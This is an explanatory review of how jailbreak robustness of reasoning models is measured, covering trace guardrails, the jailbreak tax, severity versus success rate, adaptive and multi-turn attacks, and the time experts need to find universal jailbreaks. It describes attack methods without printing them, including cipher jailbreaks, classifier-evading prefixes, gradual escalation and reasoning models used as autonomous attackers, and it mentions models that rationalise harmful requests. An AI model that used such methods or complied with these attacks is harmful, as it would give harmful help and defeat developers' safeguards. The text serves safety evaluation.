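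A developer who wants to show the trace could filter it first. *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 guardrail models, which are classifiers that flag unsafe text, on 5,000 responses from reasoning models. In one response, the model described ways to get a banned item past airport security in its trace and then refused to help. The paper measured accuracy with the F1 score, which falls with both missed harm and false alarms. Fourteen of the 18 guardrails scored highest on prompts, lower on answers and lowest on traces. The best guardrail on traces scored 86.1% on answers and 84.3% on traces, while WildGuard scored 69.9% on answers and 59.6% on traces.

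A majority vote of three language models supplied most of the labels treated as correct. If those models also judge traces less accurately than answers, some of the apparent guardrail errors may be labeling mistakes. Jailbreak research has the same problem, because a score that includes the trace may contain more judge error than one based on the answer alone.

Researchers can also grade the reasoning trace and the answer separately, then combine the grades. When Latif and colleagues trained VibeThinker-3B to be safer, they graded the harm in each part from 1 to 5 and gave the answer three quarters of the weight. A refusal after a fully harmful trace received a reward of 0.75 out of 1, while a fully harmful answer after a harmless trace received 0.25. They chose the weights for simplicity. When the trace is visible, there is little reason to count the same instructions three times as heavily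 in the answer as in the trace.

### How much ability a jailbroken model keeps

Getting past a refusal doesn't guarantee a useful answer. A model that has to decode a cipher, play a character and write its reply in emoji may make mistakes it wouldn't otherwise make. Researchers call this loss of ability the jailbreak tax. StrongREJECT's score doesn't fully capture the tax because it doesn't measure whether an answer is correct.

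Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, measured the tax on five Claude models. They applied 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced attackers, to harmless biology questions with known answers. For each jailbreak, they tried ten ways of asking the question and kept the best result, as a determined attacker would. If a model answers a share A₀ of questions correctly without a jailbreak and A₁ with one, the relative loss is

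$$d=\frac{A_0-A_1}{A_0}$$

When jailbroken, Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, while Claude Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking lost 7.7%. Even then, it did better on all five benchmarks than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak. An attacker may therefore get more from jailbreaking a strong model than from using a weaker one that answers freely.

Much of the difference comes from decoding, since 19 of the 28 jailbreaks used ciphers and Claude Opus 4.5 could read several that Haiku 4.5 couldn't. The gap between Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 doesn't show the effect of reasoning alone, because the models also differ in general ability. But Zhu and colleagues also tested Opus 4.6 without extended thinking, and turning it on substantially increased the share of jailbreaks that caused almost no loss. One possible reason is that the model can decode the question and reason about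 it in plain language in its trace. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work in which models reasoned poorly when they had to write their reasoning in cipher.

Jailbreaks reduced accuracy more on tasks that needed more reasoning. Zhu and colleagues measured how much each benchmark relied on reasoning by comparing the models' accuracy when they answered directly and when they reasoned first, without any jailbreak. Reasoning added 25 points on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, but only 1 point on the biology questions from WMDP, which mostly test recall. Across all models, jailbreaks reduced accuracy by 21.8% on GPQA Diamond and 12.0% on WMDP. The pattern is based on only five benchmarks, which also differ in length and subject.

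A preliminary test in which a version of Opus 4.6 trained only to be helpful worked as an agent on a longer task found a larger average loss of 40%. Zhu and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that small errors build up over many steps. For example, a model that gets each step right 98% of the time would complete a ten-step task correctly 82% of the time. If a jailbreak lowered the rate per step to 90%, the rate for the whole task would fall to 35%.

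Some attacks barely reduce a model's accuracy. Boundary Point Jailbreaking searches for text that gets a request past a developer's classifiers when placed before it. Since the request stays in plain words, the model has nothing to decode. On the three models with such classifiers, this attack got 92% to 100% of 25 harmful biology prompts past them. Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking lost about 2% of its accuracy under the attack. Zhu and colleagues conclude that developers shouldn't rely on jailbreaks making a model less capable.

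Their average for all 28 jailbreaks is less directly relevant to risk, because most of those attacks don't get past Anthropic's current classifiers. The study also covers only one developer's models and assumes that losses on harmless questions carry over to harmful ones. It still shows that success rate and answer quality need to be measured on the same attack. Zhu and colleagues cite an earlier study in which the loss ranged from almost nothing for many-shot prompting to over 90% for attacks that reword the request, such as PAIR and TAP. A high success rate for PAIR may therefore overstate how much help the attacker gets.

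### When fewer successes can mean more harm

In *Does Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Really Reduce Harmfulness from Jailbreaking?*, Lu, Fan and colleagues (2025) argue that reasoning has two opposite effects. It makes a model less likely to comply, but it makes the answer more detailed when the model does comply. They score the harm in a text T by adding up its topics, each weighted by how dangerous it is, f, and how much detail the text gives, g:

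$$H(T)=\sum_{k} f(P_k)\,g(P_k)$$

Here P_k is the k-th topic. Lu and colleagues then prove that reasoning lowers the share of a model's output that is harmful, assuming that each round of reasoning can reclassify safe-looking content as dangerous but never the reverse. Yong and Bach's self-jailbreaking models did the reverse when they invented innocent reasons for harmful requests. Lu and colleagues also assume that reasoning never reduces detail. The proof therefore shows what follows if both effects exist, but only experiments can show that they do.

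Lu and colleagues compared three reasoning models with similar models that don't reason, using four attacks and the 520 AdvBench requests. The reasoning model answered fewer requests in 11 of the 12 comparisons, but in seven of those 11 the gap was under 3 points. Judges then compared the two models' responses side by side and picked the one that was more harmful and more specific. The ratios below divide the reasoning model's wins (the times its response was picked) by its losses, counting each draw as half a win and half a loss. The second column gives GPT-4's average harm rating, from 1 to 5, for individual responses to Lu and colleagues' own multi-turn attack.

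| Reasoning model and comparison model | Average score, reasoning against comparison | GPT-4 ratio | Claude ratio | Llama ratio | Human ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview and GPT-4o | 4.57 against 4.75 | 1.33 | 1.46 | 1.12 | 1.73 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview and Qwen2.5-32B | 4.19 against 4.76 | 1.11 | 1.05 | 0.77 | 1.06 |
| DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 | 4.58 against 4.74 | 1.67 | 1.10 | 1.01 | Not tested |

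Most of the ratios are above 1, as Lu and colleagues predicted. The ratio of 1.73 from the human volunteers means o1-preview's response won about 63% of the comparisons. But the volunteers judged at most 150 pairs, so the 1.06 for QwQ can't be distinguished from a tie. GPT-4 judged the reasoning model's responses more harmful in side-by-side comparisons, but gave them lower average scores when it rated responses one at a time. The side-by-side instructions included specificity as a criterion, which may favour longer responses whether or not they are more useful.

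Lu and colleagues also prompted ordinary models to reason step by step, without changing their weights, and every model answered fewer harmful requests. The effect on severity is unclear, because the paper's text reports that the answers became more harmful, but the chart caption gives the opposite reading of the same numbers. The evidence that reasoning makes jailbroken answers more harmful is therefore suggestive at best. There is stronger evidence that more capable models give more useful answers, and reasoning often makes a model more capable.

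If the claim is right, the attack success rate alone can rank two models wrongly. The expected harm per request is

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{harm}]=P(\text{success})\times\mathbb{E}[s\mid\text{success}]$$

where s is the severity of the answer on a scale from 0 to 1. An invented example shows how the ranking can reverse:

| | Attack success rate | Average severity of a success | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
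| Model without reasoning | 20% | 0.3 | 0.06 |
| Reasoning model | 10% | 0.8 | 0.08 |

Jailbreaks succeed half as often against the reasoning model, but its harmful answers are about 2.7 times as severe, so its expected harm is about a third higher. In general, the model with the lower success rate is still more dangerous if its severity is higher by a larger factor than its success rate is lower.

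The severity of harmful answers could differ about twofold between real models. Suppose a weak model answers 60% of technical questions correctly and a strong model answers 90%. If jailbreaking cuts the weak model's accuracy by a third and the strong model's by 8% in relative terms, their accuracies fall to 40% and 83%. If severity is proportional to accuracy, jailbreaks must succeed less than half as often on the strong model for it to cause less expected harm.

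Severity may not be proportional to accuracy, though. Instructions that are 80% correct may be useless if the remaining step is essential, or nearly as useful as complete ones if the attacker can find the rest with a web search. Averaging over all requests can also hide the most important cases, because a model that writes slightly nastier insults could have the same expected harm as one that gives slightly better help with a weapon. Reporting severity separately for each kind of request would avoid this problem.

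## Whether the gap survives attackers who adapt and try again

Many comparisons so far have sent every model the same prepared prompts, but a real attacker can read a refusal, change the request and try again. Such an attacker may close the gap if reasoning only helps a model recognise familiar jailbreaks, but the gap may grow if reasoning helps the model work out the purpose of each new message. Researchers therefore dispute whether a gap measured with fixed prompts predicts how well models will resist persistent attackers.

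### Why the attacker should know the defence

Suppose the developer of the model that must never reveal a detective film's ending notices that people get round the rule by asking for a story. The developer trains the model to refuse such stories, then tests it with 100 story prompts from the internet, and none of them works. Someone who knows about the training could still ask for a crossword with the culprit's name as an answer, and the test doesn't show how the model would respond.

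Let R(a, M) be the success rate of attack a on model M, and let A be all the attacks that an attacker could find within a given budget. A fixed test measures the rate for one attack, a₀, chosen in advance. If A includes a₀, the best attack does at least as well:

$$R^*(M)=\max_{a\in A}R(a,M)\;\ge\;R(a_0,M)$$

If the judging is accurate, a measured success rate is therefore a lower bound on what the best attacker could achieve. A measured gap is the difference between two lower bounds, so it can even have the wrong sign. For example, fixed prompts might succeed 5% of the time on a reasoning model and 20% on an ordinary one, while the best attacks succeed 70% of the time on the reasoning model and 60% on the ordinary one.

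In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 recently published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, using the attack they thought most likely to beat each one. The attacks included gradient methods, reinforcement learning, a genetic search and a competition with over 500 human participants. The researchers allowed large computing budgets because they wanted to know whether each defence worked at all, not how much computing it took to break. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the developers of the majority had reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers checked the successful attacks by hand.

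The study didn't compare reasoning models with other models, so it can't show that a gap between them would close in the same way. It does show that a near-zero attack success rate with old prompts is weak evidence of robustness.

The same problem affects tests of current models. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models*, which used 7,826 harmful requests, fixed disguises almost always failed against both models. Attacks that revised their prompts over several rounds accounted for most of the remaining successes. A test with only fixed disguises would have shown little difference between the two models.

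### Reasoning models as attackers

Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2026), in *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents*, used four reasoning models as attackers: DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 3 Mini and Qwen3 235B. Each attacker held a ten-turn conversation with each of nine target models about each of 70 harmful requests. Unlike in PAIR, the target could see the whole conversation so far, so the attacker could begin with harmless questions and escalate gradually. Three judge models scored every response from 0 to 5, with 5 meaning detailed instructions that a layperson could follow.

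The paper's headline success rate is 97.14%, or 68 of the 70 requests. A request counted as a success if at least one of the 36 attacker-target pairs produced a top-scoring response. With ten turns per conversation, each request had 360 chances to succeed. The headline rate also can't be lower than the rate for the weakest target, so including one weak model raises it even though the other eight are no easier to jailbreak.

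The rates for individual targets are more informative. They count a request as a success if any of the four attackers got a top-scoring response from that target. In the 2025 preprint of the paper, Hagendorff and colleagues also give 95% confidence intervals:

| Target | Successful requests (of 70) | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 63 | 90.0% | 80.8% to 95.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 | 71.4% | 59.9% to 80.7% |
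| Qwen3 30B | 50 | 71.4% | 59.9% to 80.7% |
| GPT-4o | 43 | 61.4% | 49.7% to 72.0% |
| o4-mini | 24 | 34.3% | 24.3% to 46.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 23 | 32.9% | 23.0% to 44.5% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 2 | 2.9% | 0.8% to 9.8% |

Testing only direct requests, without any conversation, would have hidden almost all of these differences. When Hagendorff and colleagues sent the 70 requests directly, DeepSeek-V3 gave the most top-scoring responses, just three. The gap between any two targets was at most about 4 percentage points, compared with 87 between DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 4 Sonnet in conversation. Claude 4 Sonnet also had the third-highest average harm score on direct requests, 0.46 out of 5, but was by far the hardest target to jailbreak in conversation. The direct averages were all so low that their order may be due to chance, which is another reason not to rank models by them.

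The table gives only limited evidence about whether a target model's reasoning helps it resist attacks. o4-mini, which reasons, resisted much better than GPT-4o, another OpenAI model that doesn't. But Llama 3.1 70B, which doesn't reason either, did as well as o4-mini. Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3 30B can answer with or without a reasoning trace, and the paper's methods section doesn't say which setting the researchers used. These results fit the view that the developer's safety training matters more than whether the model reasons.

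Hagendorff and colleagues conclude that reasoning is essential to the attack, because only 4 of 900 responses got the top score when they used DeepSeek-V3, a model without reasoning, as the attacker on ten of the requests. But the responses drawn by Qwen3 235B, a reasoning model, had an even lower average harm score, 0.55 compared with 0.89 for DeepSeek-V3. Qwen3 often revealed its strategy to the target, or stopped acting as the attacker and tried to prevent the jailbreak. The other three attackers averaged between 1.7 and 2.2. Reasoning may help a model plan an attack, but one attacker without it is too few to show that it is necessary, especially as PAIR and TAP had already succeeded with ordinary models as attackers.

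The researchers also tested a defence that added a fixed safety instruction to every message the target received. With DeepSeek-R1 attacking on ten requests, only 5 of 900 responses then got the top score. DeepSeek-R1 could respond to each refusal, but it had not been told about the added instruction, and nobody had adjusted its strategy to get round it. By Nasr and colleagues' standard, this first result is promising but does not yet show that the defence is robust.

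### One message or a whole conversation

Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, compared single messages with conversations on 15 commercial models. They work for Cisco, which sells security products and so has a commercial interest in finding that models need extra protection. Each model received 2,006 single prompts and about 466 attacks in conversations, in which the attacker could reframe a refused request, adopt a persona or escalate gradually. These are the success rates for nine of the models:

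| Model | Single message | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.7% | 23.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Nova Lite | 63.6% | 28.9% |
| Nova Micro | 64.9% | 30.9% |

The models rank very differently in conversation than on single messages. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite and the non-reasoning version of xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast were equally easy to attack with a single message, but in conversation Nova had the lowest attack success rate of all 15 models and Grok had the highest, 80 points apart. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 differed by half a point on single messages and by over 13 points in conversation.

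Some of this reordering probably comes from differences between the two sets of attacks. All three Nova models had much lower attack success rates in conversation, even though an attacker with more turns could open with the best single message and should do at least as well. The conversations must therefore have used different requests or less effective wording. Conley and Chang also chose prompts partly because they were known to work, and some of the conversations tested prompt extraction rather than jailbreaking. Sending the same requests in both tests would show how much the conversation itself contributes.

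The two Grok rows are more useful because they compare reasoning on and off with the same tests. Turning reasoning on lowered the attack success rate by 10 points for single messages and by 45 points in conversation. Testing only single messages would have shown the right direction but badly underestimated the gap. The 45-point difference is too large to be due to chance. Each conversation contained nearly five attacks on average, and these may tend to succeed or fail together. But even if each of the roughly 97 conversations per setting counts as one observation, the margin of error is only about 12 points.

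This is strong evidence that reasoning can protect a model against an attacker who adapts, provided that the two Grok settings share the same weights and filters. Conley and Chang treat them as one model with a single option changed, which outsiders can't confirm. The result doesn't hold for every model. In Yang's tests, GCG and AutoDAN attacks on Qwen3 usually succeeded more often with thinking on. Conversational attacks on Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning on still succeeded more often than those on all but one of the other developers' models.

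Conley and Chang took the success labels from Cisco's testing system and don't report how often those labels were wrong. If the system made different kinds of mistakes on answers with reasoning than on answers without it, those mistakes could explain part of the Grok gap, though an error of 45 points would be surprising.

### Keeping a correct answer under pressure

Users can also pressure a model over a conversation without asking for anything harmful. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, gave nine reasoning models multiple-choice questions on 39 subjects. Whenever a model answered correctly, they challenged it with eight follow-up messages in random order. The messages included a question about whether it was sure, a claim that most people disagreed, and a suggestion of a particular wrong answer.

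Their main score gives early mistakes more weight than later ones:

$$\text{PWC}=\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}s_i\,\gamma^i,\qquad 0<\gamma<\tfrac12$$

Here s_i is 1 if the answer at position i is correct and 0 if not. Because γ is below one half, a mistake lowers the score by more than all later mistakes combined could. With γ = 0.4 and three answers, a model that gets only the first one right scores 1, while a model that gets only the last two right scores 0.4 + 0.16 = 0.56.

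Eight of the nine reasoning models scored significantly higher than GPT-4o, the only non-reasoning model tested, although the differences were small to moderate. Seven of the reasoning models gave correct answers in 95% to 99% of the follow-up rounds, compared with 91% for GPT-4o, 90% for DeepSeek-R1 and 86% for Claude 4.5. Suggesting a specific wrong answer was one of the two most effective challenges for every model, and claiming to be an expert was the least effective overall.

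These results support the idea that reasoning helps a model keep its conclusion under pressure. But they concern accuracy, and a model that keeps its answer to a history question may still comply with a harmful request. Claude 4.5 was the easiest model to talk out of a correct answer, yet only 11% to 14% of conversational attacks succeeded against the three Claude 4.5 models that Conley and Chang tested. Grok 4.1 had the highest consistency score, but 43% of attacks succeeded against Grok 4.1 Fast even with reasoning on. The versions may not match exactly, but the contrast suggests that keeping correct answers and refusing harmful requests come from different training.

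Li and colleagues also sent the same eight messages whatever the model replied, so their test didn't cover attackers who adapt. An attacker who argued against the reasons the model actually gave might do better. GPT-4o was the only non-reasoning model in the comparison, so its age and other training could also explain the gap.

### Measuring effort instead of success

If attackers eventually succeed against every model, the attack success rate after a long attempt will be near 100% for all of them, but the time or money an attacker needs can still differ greatly between models.

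The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) records how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), they had found one for every system they had tested. For one leading system, they needed 10 minutes to get help with biological misuse, using a publicly known weakness. For another, released six months later, they needed over 7 hours and had to develop a new jailbreak. Both attacks reached similar success rates, so comparing only the final rates would have missed a roughly 40-fold difference in the time needed.

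A simple model shows how both measures can be right. If the experts have a constant chance λ per hour of finding a universal jailbreak, the probability that they have found one after t hours is

$$P(\text{found by } t)=1-e^{-\lambda t}$$

Suppose the experts take an average of 10 minutes to break one system and 7 hours to break another. After one hour, they would have a 99.8% chance of having broken the first and a 13% chance of having broken the second. After 40 hours, both chances would be above 99%. The size of the gap depends on when the test stops, just as it depends on the number of attempts per request.

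Effort figures are often very uncertain because they may come from a single search by one team. Under the same assumption, the ratio of two single search times falls within a factor of 39 of the true ratio 95% of the time. A measured ratio of 42 (7 hours against 10 minutes) is then compatible with a true ratio from about 1 to 1,600. Skilled teams probably vary less, since they start with the methods most likely to work, but one search per system can't establish that one system is exactly 40 times as hard to break as another.

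The time testers need also depends on what they know and can see. OpenAI has given AISI's testers unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models with some guardrails removed, and access to the reasoning of its safety monitors. It also switched off some protections so the testers could attack the others separately. An outsider without this help might need far longer. But once someone publishes a jailbreak, a novice can copy it in minutes. The 10-minute figure relied on other people's earlier work.

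The effort needed to jailbreak a single model also varies with the type of request. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk on AISI's results, reported that it took 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. A universal jailbreak for biology is therefore little evidence of how hard it is to get help with fraud, and comparing two models requires testing them on the same kind of request. Davies also reported that open-weight models were 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

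AISI found little connection between a model's general ability and its resistance to attack. Among models in a public competition, scores on GPQA's science questions explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). AISI attributes the differences mainly to how much work developers put into their defences. Reasoning usually raises scores on such questions, so this is evidence against the idea that better reasoning alone makes a model harder to jailbreak. Training a model to reason about safety may still help, and AISI lists OpenAI's deliberative alignment among the measures behind recent improvements.

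Success rates and the effort needed for a jailbreak can give very different impressions of the same model. On OpenAI's own set of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, GPT-5.6 Sol refused only 59% of requests, compared with 91.5% for the later GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI credits new training for the improvement. But GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* for which FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak below an estimated $14,000. The results probably differ because OpenAI's figure mostly measures the model's own refusals, while FAR.AI's attackers also had to get past the filters. The $14,000 is only a minimum, because FAR.AI's search ended without a success. Claude Fable 5 also survived the whole search, so the test can't show which of the two models is harder to break.

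Developers sometimes report search effort as computation. OpenAI spent over 700,000 GPU hours, or about 80 years on a single chip, searching automatically for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. Such a total shows how hard the developer looked, but to compare two models, researchers would also need to know how many jailbreaks each search found and how early. GPU hours, dollars and expert hours also can't be converted into one another at a fixed rate.

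### What each measure can show about a gap

| Measure | What a gap can show | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate with fixed prompts | One model resists those prompts better | The developer may have trained the model on them |
| Success rate with an adaptive attacker | One model resists better at that budget | The attacker may suit one model better than the other |
| Success rate in conversation | One model holds up better as the attacker responds to it | The requests may differ from those in single-message tests |
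| Time or cost to a first universal jailbreak | One system takes more work to break | Skill, access and luck affect a single search |

A success rate is usually more precise than an estimate of the effort needed to find a universal jailbreak, since researchers can test hundreds of requests. It can also reveal harmful answers that attackers can get without a universal jailbreak. Effort is closer to what deters an attacker, but a model that takes great effort to jailbreak universally can still answer many individual requests. Suppose separate tricks together get one model to answer 30% of requests, but no single trick works on more than a few of them, so the model never yields a universal jailbreak. On another model, every trick fails except one, which takes a week to find and raises the success rate from zero to close to 100%.

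Researchers could measure how reasoning affects attackers' effort by having several independent teams attack the same model with thinking on and off. The closest test to this used human attackers on o1-preview, and attempts per success roughly doubled from the lowest level of computation to the highest. If search times vary as much as they do in the simple model, researchers would need about 17 successful searches at each setting to rule out chance as the explanation for a measured doubling in average time. The o1-preview test had 20 successes at each level, but each was a single harmful answer. Collecting 17 universal jailbreaks at each setting would take far more work, especially for a system that takes experts 7 hours to break once.
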